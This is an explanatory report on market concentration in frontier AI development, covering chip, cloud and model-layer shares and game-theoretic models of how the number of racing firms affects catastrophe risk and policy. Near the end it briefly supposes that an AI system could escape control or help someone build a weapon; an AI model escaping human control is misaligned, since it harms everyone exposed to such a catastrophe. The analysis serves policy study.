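# Concentration in AI development: choosing the industry's structure or regulating its conduct

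## How concentrated AI development is, and the two ways to act on it

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. At the end of 2026 only a handful of firms do this. They depend on another handful for chips and data centers, and they race one another because each expects a large extra reward for reaching the next level of capability first. The number of firms is a result of costs, investors' bets and a few acquisitions, rather than anyone's decision. Governments therefore face the question of whether there should be one frontier developer, three or twenty, and whether the market, a competition authority or a legislature should settle that.

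Some people favor having fewer AI firms because they worry that competitive pressure leads firms to skimp on safety, while others worry that a few firms, or one, will end up with too much power. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for AI models, warn that competition may tempt developers to cut corners. They also warn that if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work), a concentrated market would give the AGI's owners power far beyond the economy. A different approach, which some people prefer, is to leave the number of firms alone and write rules for what they do.

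### Five layers

A chatbot depends on a chain of suppliers. One company designs the chips, another manufactures them, a cloud company installs them in data centers and rents them out, a developer trains a model on them, and another company builds the product that people use. Some companies do several of these jobs.

Nvidia dominates chip design. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers, and a gross margin of 74.8%. Estimates of its market share depend heavily on what is counted. Korinek and Vipra cite a figure of 98% for early 2024, but that covers only graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts Nvidia at over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, with Google and Amazon, which design their own, making up most of the rest.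 The research group Epoch AI tracks six designers: those three, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's main rivals, Google and Amazon, are also customers it needs. Its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI, which cites the company's disclosures.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, held a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Those shares cover chips for phones and laptops as well as AI. In the following quarter, TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4%, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기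 연속 사상 최대*. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that suppliers have noticed the company asserting its bargaining power more openly.

Three firms lead the cloud computing market, though several others are significant. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's share at 26%, Microsoft's at 19%, Google's at 16%, and Oracle's and Alibaba's at 4% each. Over a year, Amazon's share fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three. Two AI developers, Anthropic and SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's xAI earlier in 2026), entered the top ten for the first time.

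These figures cover spending on every kind of cloud service. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

How many firms count at the model layer depends on the yardstick. Computing power is the easiest thing to compare, and the usual unit is the H100-equivalent: a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. These are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for December 2025:

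| Developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how much of each company's hardware goes to its AI lab and how much to advertising, search or cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) omits Chinese developers because the research has so far covered only the largest US-based firms.

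A company can also have chips without having the best model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the apparent leaders, with Google DeepMind behind them in coding by AI agents but still in contention, and Meta spending heavily to catch up. The number of American frontier developers could therefore reasonably be put at two, three or five. Anthropic, one of the two leaders, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

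Applications are the most crowded part of the AI supply chain. Any company can pay for access to a model and build a product on it, and by late 2024 people had made more than a hundred thousand custom versions of ChatGPT. But the most used applications belong to companies that also operate further up the chain. OpenAI serves around one billion users directly, and Google and Microsoft put AI models into office software that people already have.

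### Why few firms train frontier models

The basic reason is the shape of the costs. Korinek and Vipra separate three kinds: a large fixed cost to train a model in the first place, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. If training costs F, serving one user costs c, and the firm has q users, then

average cost per user = F/q + c.

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving it costs $20 per user per year (invented numbers). If the training cost is spread over one year, a firm with 10 million users has a total cost of $120 per user, while a firm with 100 million has a total cost of $30 per user. Economists call this drop in cost per user an economy of scale. The larger firm can charge $40 and make a profit, but the smaller one can't survive either by matching that price or by charging more. Models also have economies of scope, because the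 same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, so one training bill covers many markets.

F, the cost of staying at the frontier, has also been growing fast. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power in frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and that spending on it roughly tripled each year. As a rough illustration, suppose customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each firm $15 billion. Four firms can break even, but only two can if that cost doubles and the market doesn't grow. Korinek and Vipra see the rising cost as a growing push towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. They add that the market is growing too, and do not predict which will grow faster.

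Two years later, the answer is still unclear. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, but the company still had an operating loss that quarter.

A new firm needs more than money to enter the industry, because chips and researchers are both scarce. Researchers want enough computing power to do interesting work, and they want to work with one another. To hire them away from the leading firms, a new firm therefore has to pay a premium and already have the chips.

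Data can add to concentration in two ways. First, firms such as Google and Meta hold large private stores of text and video, which became more valuable as websites started to block the programs that collect training data. Second, a model with more users generates more data to learn from, which improves the model and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this second effect is real but modest, because user data is not the main source of a model's quality. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that trailing firms can narrow the gap if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before.

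### Tipping and vertical integration

Together, these forces may cause the market to tip, meaning that one or a few firms pull so far ahead that the rest give up. Korinek and Vipra take this pattern from digital platforms, where many firms enter and lose money for years, each hoping to be the survivor. Eventually the losses become too great, most firms leave, and those that remain raise prices.

AI in 2024 did fit the early stage of this pattern. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This was close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which rivals with similar products undercut one another until price equals the cost of serving one more customer. At that price no firm recovers the cost of training its models, so such fierce competition is weak evidence that the market will stay competitive. Some firms had in effect already dropped out. Microsoft hired most of the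 staff of the startup Inflection AI in March 2024 and paid $650 million for a license, and Amazon and Google struck similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

The comparison with platforms is flawed, though, because people joined social networks where their friends were, while a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else joins. Habit keeps ChatGPT users in place, but less strongly than friends keep people on a social network.

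AI development has a pressure toward concentration that platforms lacked, because a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. If the work does not get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage compounds. The evidence for this was thin in 2024, when Korinek and Vipra cited Google's remark that AI wrote over a quarter of its new code. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae (2026). No developer has pulled far ahead of all the others so far, so either the effect is weak or the rivals all benefit from it too.

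The second route to concentration is vertical integration, where one company combines several layers of the chain. Google is the clearest case: it designs its own chips, called TPUs, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Epoch AI finds that TPUs made Google the largest holder of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia is expanding from chips toward models. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

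Such combinations can help customers. If a chip designer and a cloud company each add 50% to their costs, the customer pays 2.25 times the original cost, whereas a merged firm might add its margin only once. Combinations can also do harm, because a firm that owns an input can refuse to sell it to rivals or sell it to them on bad terms. Contracts can have the same effects as a merger. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to cripple OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon, so it depends less on Microsoft.

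### What keeps the field open

In October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field 18 months before. That count comes from *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work for the Institute for New Economic Thinking; the paper itself, a month later, gives the number as 16. When Korinek and Vipra first wrote about the market in September 2023, they described a single firm with a clear lead.

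The number needs care. It counts firms that had passed a fixed and aging mark, which is easier than reaching the front. Korinek and Vipra use a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which, and the difference in score Δ gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

The best model in November 2024 scored 1340 and the original GPT-4 scored 1186, which gave the newer model a 71% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison. Its chance against the fourth-ranked developer's best model was under 58%. The top four developers were therefore close, while the other dozen or so were spread over a wider band. By the end of 2026, matching the original GPT-4 is no longer evidence that a developer is at the frontier. Competing there also takes more computing power than it did. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and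 the end of 2025.

However, matching last year's leader has become cheap enough for firms that could never have afforded to be first. OpenAI cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4 appeared. More recently, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

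Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are close behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on December 3, 2026, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If he is right, any closed model that beats Kimi is less than three months behind the best.

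The true gap may be larger, for two reasons. Raschka compared Kimi with publicly available models, and developers may hold back stronger ones. The gap also differs by skill, and Epoch AI (2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Even so, a customer who will accept a model from last spring can choose from many sellers, which limits what the leaders can charge for ordinary work.

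Newcomers with enough money have also reached the front quickly. xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Epoch AI nonetheless expects computing power to become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and all five developers in the table probably used less than half. But the two leaders' computing power is growing faster than the total. If their combined share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, it reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and it depends on the companies finding the money to keep growing that fast.

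### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One takes each firm's market share in percent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while a market of ten equal-sized firms scores 1,000. Squaring market shares gives large firms more weight, so a market with one large firm and many small ones scores higher than a market with the same number of equal-sized firms.

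Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of sales. The index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and the index rises to 900 + 625 + 625 + 400 = 2,550. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 15 × 10 = 300. Under the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2023, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that raises the index by more than 100 in such a market is presumed unlawful. The two firms in this example would have to rebut that presumption.

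By the same calculation, the cloud shares Haranas lists above give an index of roughly 1,350, which is below the threshold. In contract chipmaking, the top three firms alone bring the index to over 5,300.

This difference between layers matters because many developers can compete to sell models while depending on a few suppliers. If ten developers each have 10% of model sales, the concentration index for models is 1,000. If all ten rent their chips from three cloud companies with 40%, 35% and 25% of the capacity, the index for computing power is 3,450, and those three companies could decide which developers get to grow.

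OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data center from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Meta, by contrast, owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but used a good part of it to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Any single figure for concentration in AI therefore describes only one layer of the industry, and the choice of layer probably favors a particular argument.

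### Two levers

The case for either kind of government action usually starts from an externality, a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others, so the firm does not count it. A developer that skips a month of testing keeps the extra month of revenue. If the model then helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Benefits can also fall on others, as when a developer publishes a safety technique and its rivals use it for free.

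Structural policy changes how many firms there are, how large they are, who owns them or which layers they combine. Examples would be blocking Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face or founding a state-owned developer. Conduct regulation sets rules for what firms may do, however many there are. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to manage risks and document their work. Much of what firms do about safety still depends on voluntary commitments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, and note that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

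Antitrust enforcement, the use of competition law against harmful mergers, agreements and abuses of market power, can change an industry's structure or regulate its conduct. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. If an inquiry like this had ended in an order to sell a stake, the remedy would have been structural, whereas an order to drop an exclusive contract would have regulated conduct.

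The two approaches also affect each other. Korinek and Vipra point out that the AI Act's disclosure rules could help newcomers learn from established models, while its paperwork could burden small developers most because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. A rule about testing or record-keeping can therefore reduce the number of firms even if no one intended it to.

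## A model in which more firms make the race more dangerous

If governments can change the number of frontier developers, on purpose or by accident, they need to know whether a smaller number would be safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), uses a mathematical model to study this question. It concludes that splitting an industry among more firms makes it both faster and more dangerous, an idea that goes back to a short model from 2013.

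### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

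Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and now runs a little more risk when it does. The two balance at s = µ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster

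1 − µ/(en),

or zero if µ is larger than en. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter, so carelessness costs it less.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
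|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowing where they stand makes the race more dangerous because it gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut them to stay ahead.

Adding teams can also lower the risk, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on precautions under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues treated this as an exception, and thought the most useful way to change the number of teams was to encourage mergers.

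### Speed, safety and a fixed pool of resources

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms have limited resources and care when AI arrives, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. Each firm divides its resources, which one can think of as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom", their word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival.

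They then hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. Each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so total spending on speed rises and total spending on safety falls. AGI arrives sooner, and the chance of doom given that someone achieves AGI, which they call conditional doom risk, goes up.

A small example shows how this can happen. It is an illustration and much simpler than the paper's model. Each of N firms puts a share of its resources into speed, and its chance of winning is proportional to that share. If a firm with share x wins, it causes a disaster with probability x. Winning safely is worth V to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm V. Suppose that one firm chooses y while the other N − 1 choose x. Its expected payoff is

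V × [y(1 − y) − y² − (N − 1)x²] / [y + (N − 1)x].

The first term in the top line is the chance of winning safely, and the other two are the chance of a disaster, its own or somebody else's. In a symmetric equilibrium no firm can gain by moving away from what the others do. So one differentiates with respect to y, sets the result to zero and then puts y = x, which leaves

N(1 − 4x) = 1 − (N + 1)x, and therefore x = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

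| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20V |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09V |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24V |

If the industry has 100 units of resources, two firms devote a total of 20 to speed, and four firms devote a total of 27. The risk levels off at a third as more firms enter, so most of the increase comes from the first few rivals.

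An obvious flaw in the example is that firms lose nothing by waiting. With N = 1, the formula gives x = 0, so a single firm, which has no one to beat, never moves. This assumption about waiting also hides the paper's most interesting result.

### The critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms in the race when the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that value, the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway.

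It can be rational for a firm to race even when it expects to lose by doing so. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, a firm suffers from a disaster whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In the example with four firms, each expects to lose 0.09V. If one leaves and the other three settle at their own equilibrium, the risk is still 25%, so the firm that left expects to lose 0.25V and has no chance of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result in a separate model, where the loss from the catastrophe is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out and deters nobody.

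The critical size also matters for policy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers conditional doom risk depends on which side of the critical size the industry is on. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms.

To see why that might be, add a cost of delay to the example. Firms discount the future at a rate r, and a firm that puts a share x of its resources R into speed has a chance of xR per year of reaching AGI. The bottom line of the payoff gains a term, r/R, and the equilibrium condition becomes

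(r/R)(1 − 4x) + (N − 1)x − (3N − 1)x² = 0.

Take a discount rate of 10% a year, and compare firms that would need five years on average if they spent everything on speed (r/R = 0.5) with firms that have five times the resources and would need one year (r/R = 0.1). The risk of disaster when AGI arrives is then:

| Firms | Scarce resources | Five times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 14.5% |
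| 2 | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 30.8% |

The critical number of firms here is three, which is also where the expected payoff from AGI crosses zero. With two firms, both expect to gain from AGI, so they hurry to build it. Extra resources bring AGI close anyway, which lets them spend a larger share on safety. With four firms, each expects to lose, so they have a reason to delay AGI by holding back. That reason weakens when resources are plentiful, because AGI is then close whatever they do. With three firms, the timing of AGI doesn't matter to any of them, so resources make no difference.

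Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may derive their cutoff differently, and the number three follows from the made-up payoffs. But this version reproduces the pattern they report. It also corrects the single-firm case, in which the firm now moves and accepts a substantial risk because it considers only its own losses from a disaster.

### Four levers

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four kinds of policy and conclude only that each can improve welfare "in some environments". Welfare includes the benefits of AGI as well as the risk, so a policy that makes the race safer by delaying AGI also delays those benefits.

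Consolidation is the policy that follows most directly from the model. If two firms merge and keep all their chips and staff, fewer firms divide the same pool. In the free-delay example, going from three firms to two lowers the risk by five percentage points, while going from ten to nine lowers it by about a quarter of a point. If real races resemble this at all, a government that merged a few minor developers would gain almost nothing. The large gains come from the last mergers, down to two firms or one, which are also the mergers that people worried about concentrated power fear most.

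Limits on resources, such as a tax on computing power or a cap on chips, always slow the race in the model. Above a critical number of firms, they also make AGI safer when it comes. Below that number, they make AGI more dangerous, because firms cut back on safety to maintain their speed. A government would therefore need to know which side of the cutoff it is on. This is hard to determine because the number of American frontier developers could reasonably be two, three or five, and the cutoff itself depends on how likely the firms think doom is. In comments to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have room for both safety and new capability.

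A credible **commitment** by one firm to move carefully gives its competitors less reason to rush, and UChicago Harris reports that all of them can end up better off. In the two-firm example with free delay, if one firm binds itself to spend 10% on speed instead of 20%, its rival's best reply is to come down to about 15%, and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The committed firm's payoff rises from 0.20V to 0.22V, while its rival's rises to 0.38V, so each would prefer the other to make the promise. The promise must also be hard to break, because the careful firm would do better still by speeding up again once its rival has slowed.

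The same promise works less well with more firms. When one of four firms commits to spending 10%, the others cut their spending only from 27% to 25%. Overall risk falls from 27% to 24%, but the firm's own expected loss grows from 0.09V to 0.13V. A more modest promise, to spend 25%, would leave it very slightly better off, so unilateral commitments sometimes benefit the firms that make them.

**Cautious public entry** adds a developer with different goals from the private firms, which can reduce the risk even in a model where more firms generally increase it. UChicago Harris describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the example with three private firms, adding a project as large as each of them, with its allocation to speed fixed at 10%, lowers the risk from 25% to 24%. An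 ordinary fourth firm would raise it to 27%.

However, the example supports only half of the argument. The risk falls because the careful public project sometimes wins, but the private firms become very slightly more reckless, at 25.4%. A public developer also has to be a serious contender to reduce the risk much this way. If it spends only 1% on speed, it almost never wins and the risk hardly changes.

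### What the result depends on

Most of the danger comes from the winner taking everything, which makes a small lead worth a great deal of risk. Suppose that when one firm wins safely, every other firm still gets half of V, perhaps because it can copy the technology within months. In the free-delay example, the risk then drops from 27% to 16% with four firms and from 20% to 11% with two. Sharing the prize among four firms therefore reduces the risk more than removing two of them, which only lowers it to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that lowering their enmity parameter always lowers the risk.

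The size of the real prize is hard to estimate. The best open-weight model is only months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that a lead in ordinary products is not worth much for long. But if AI systems that build their successors give the leader a growing advantage, a lead of a few months could be worth nearly everything. The race depends on how large the firms believe the prize is, and their spending suggests that they expect to gain a lot from being early.

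The worked example also assumes that the firms are identical, but OpenAI used nearly three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Unequal firms may race differently. In the 2013 model, a leader known to be far ahead can take full precautions, and danger is greatest when the top two firms are close. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead links the danger to firms that are behind. A merger of the second and third firms might therefore increase the danger by creating a close rival to a leader that had been far ahead, even though it would look like an improvement if judged only by the number of firms.

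The 2013 and 2026 models also simplify timing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that firms in both models choose only once. In their own game, where firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, firms can sustain mutual restraint if the risk is high enough.

Another assumption, in both the 2013 model and the worked example, is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, every firm can bring a product to market, so the least restrained firm determines the danger for everyone. In that model, two is the worst number of firms, and adding more makes firms more careful, provided no firm values winning more than it fears disaster. With more rivals, taking extra risk is less likely to win a firm the contest but just as likely to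 destroy the firm. So the claim that more firms are worse may depend on whether a losing firm's AI can also cause a disaster. That seems plausible, since a system does not have to be the best in the world to escape control or help someone build a weapon.

The level of risk also depends on who suffers in a disaster. If a disaster harmed only the firm that caused it, the four firms in the example would choose a risk of 21% rather than 27%, and none would race at a negative expected payoff, since a firm could quit and be safe. When everyone suffers, each firm has an extra reason to win: to stop a careless rival from winning. The assumption that everyone suffers fits extinction or the collapse of an economy, but it fits a hacked hospital poorly, so the model is of little use for deciding how many firms there should be when the harms are that size.

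Finally, the case for consolidation leaves out any harm from monopoly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that a shift toward monopoly at any layer of the industry may reduce the government's leverage if one provider becomes too big to fail (CNAS, 2026). It also grants that a dispersed market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. A full comparison would have to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against higher prices, less variety and a firm that governments cannot easily refuse.

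The objection that having fewer firms would concentrate power assumes that the winner will not take all. In a true winner-take-all race, one firm ends up with AGI whether two firms started or ten. Keeping ten in the race does not prevent that monopoly and only leaves open who will hold it. If the assumption is right, the race is also less dangerous than the model suggests, which weakens the case for reducing the number of firms.

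### Why a racing firm might want rules

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk then voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh). The same month, Axios published a report by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. All of these companies kept building, which can make the requests look insincere.

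The model offers another explanation. With four firms and free delay, each firm spends 27% on speed and expects to lose 0.09V. If a common rule held all four to 10%, each would expect to gain 0.125V. A firm that cut its spending to 10% alone would expect to lose 0.13V. So a firm that cares only about its own payoff would welcome the rule but keep racing without it. Bueno de Mesquita himself concludes in UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up.

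Every firm in the example would sincerely support the rule but would break it if it could do so unseen. If the other three kept to 10%, a firm that secretly went up to about 20% would raise its expected payoff from 0.125V to 0.18V. This incentive to cheat is an argument for inspections and penalties.

It also leaves open what else a firm might want. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) says that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American labs. Concern about the race and a wish to shut out competitors are hard to tell apart even in theory. In the four-firm race, a licensing rule that drove out one rival would raise a remaining firm's expected payoff from −0.09V to zero. That firm could fully believe its own warning about the race and still prefer a version of the rule that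 its smallest competitor could not afford.

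## Fewer firms or one rule for all: what other models find

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a single model to compare having fewer firms with binding all firms to a common rule. In that model, a common rule can reduce the risk much further than removing one firm, but only if the rule allows a delay of several years.

### What a firm gives up by waiting a month

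Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research (making models stronger) and serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months regardless of the split. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of every firm.

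Slowing down lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. With the numbers Gan uses, the extra learning matters more, so delay makes the takeoff safer. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only add risk, and firms wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

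The model measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The value of a month, V, is the amount by which H falls for each extra month that the industry takes. If only one of N firms waits a month, H falls by V/N, since each firm accounts for an equal share of the danger. The firm that waits loses r because its payoff comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning the race get worse. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if V is at least

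Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the firm's hurdle. A month of delay is worth more when firms are moving fast, so firms speed up until V reaches the hurdle. A higher hurdle therefore leads to a faster race.

The discount rate r is 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. The formula multiplies it by N because a firm bears the whole loss from its own delay, while its rivals get most of the added safety. The rest of the hurdle comes from the contest for first place, where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the firms' total potential gains. At Gan's value for κ, 0.075 per month, a firm a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if it had no lead.

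Suppose the prize is worth three times as much as a firm that survives without winning it. Then π is 60% with two firms, 50% with three and 43% with four, and the hurdle (in percent a month) breaks down like this:

| Firms | Discounting | Uncounted hazard | Contest | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

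A single firm and a whole industry under a common rule both have a hurdle of 0.25%. When all the firms wait together, none falls behind, and the industry counts all of the added safety. Monopoly and a common rule therefore lead to the same speed in this model, so a government that could enforce the rule would gain no further safety by cutting the industry to one firm.

### The two policies side by side

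Gan reports these results:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing firms | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three racing firms | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing firms | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

**The 75% is an assumption, and the other probabilities depend on it.** *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, uses 75%, an 18-month takeoff and three companies "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that three racing firms would put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how dangerous the race is, only how the danger changes with the number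 of firms or the rules, if the starting point is roughly right.

If the risk under racing starts at 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The proportional reduction is still large, but the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The hurdle for three firms falls from 8.3% a month to 1.7%. Getting the same racing speed at this lower level of danger requires a much smaller κ, so by the formula above, a year's lead would multiply a firm's odds against a rival by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. The apparent importance of coming first therefore depends partly on how much danger one assumes the firms are willing to accept.

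If the starting point is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, because discounting and uncounted hazard alone make the firms go faster. This is a problem because AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, in surveys Gan cites, are between 5% and 10%. The fit also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed.

In the baseline, both policies reduce risk through delay. Going from three firms to two adds about ten months and removes 22 percentage points of risk, while the capped rule adds 12 months and removes 28 points. Each removes about 2.3 points per month of delay, so a merger reduces risk about as much as a rule that imposes the same delay. As in the previous section's example, the last merger removes the most risk. Going from two firms to one removes 47 points, while going from four to three removes only six.

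The 6% figure requires a far more drastic policy. Firms would have to put less than a thousandth of their computing power into capability research and take over four years longer than they would by racing. Gan chooses this pace to maximize the firms' combined payoff, which excludes the public's losses from waiting for useful technology and from a catastrophe. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, the usual reason for objecting to such a long delay.

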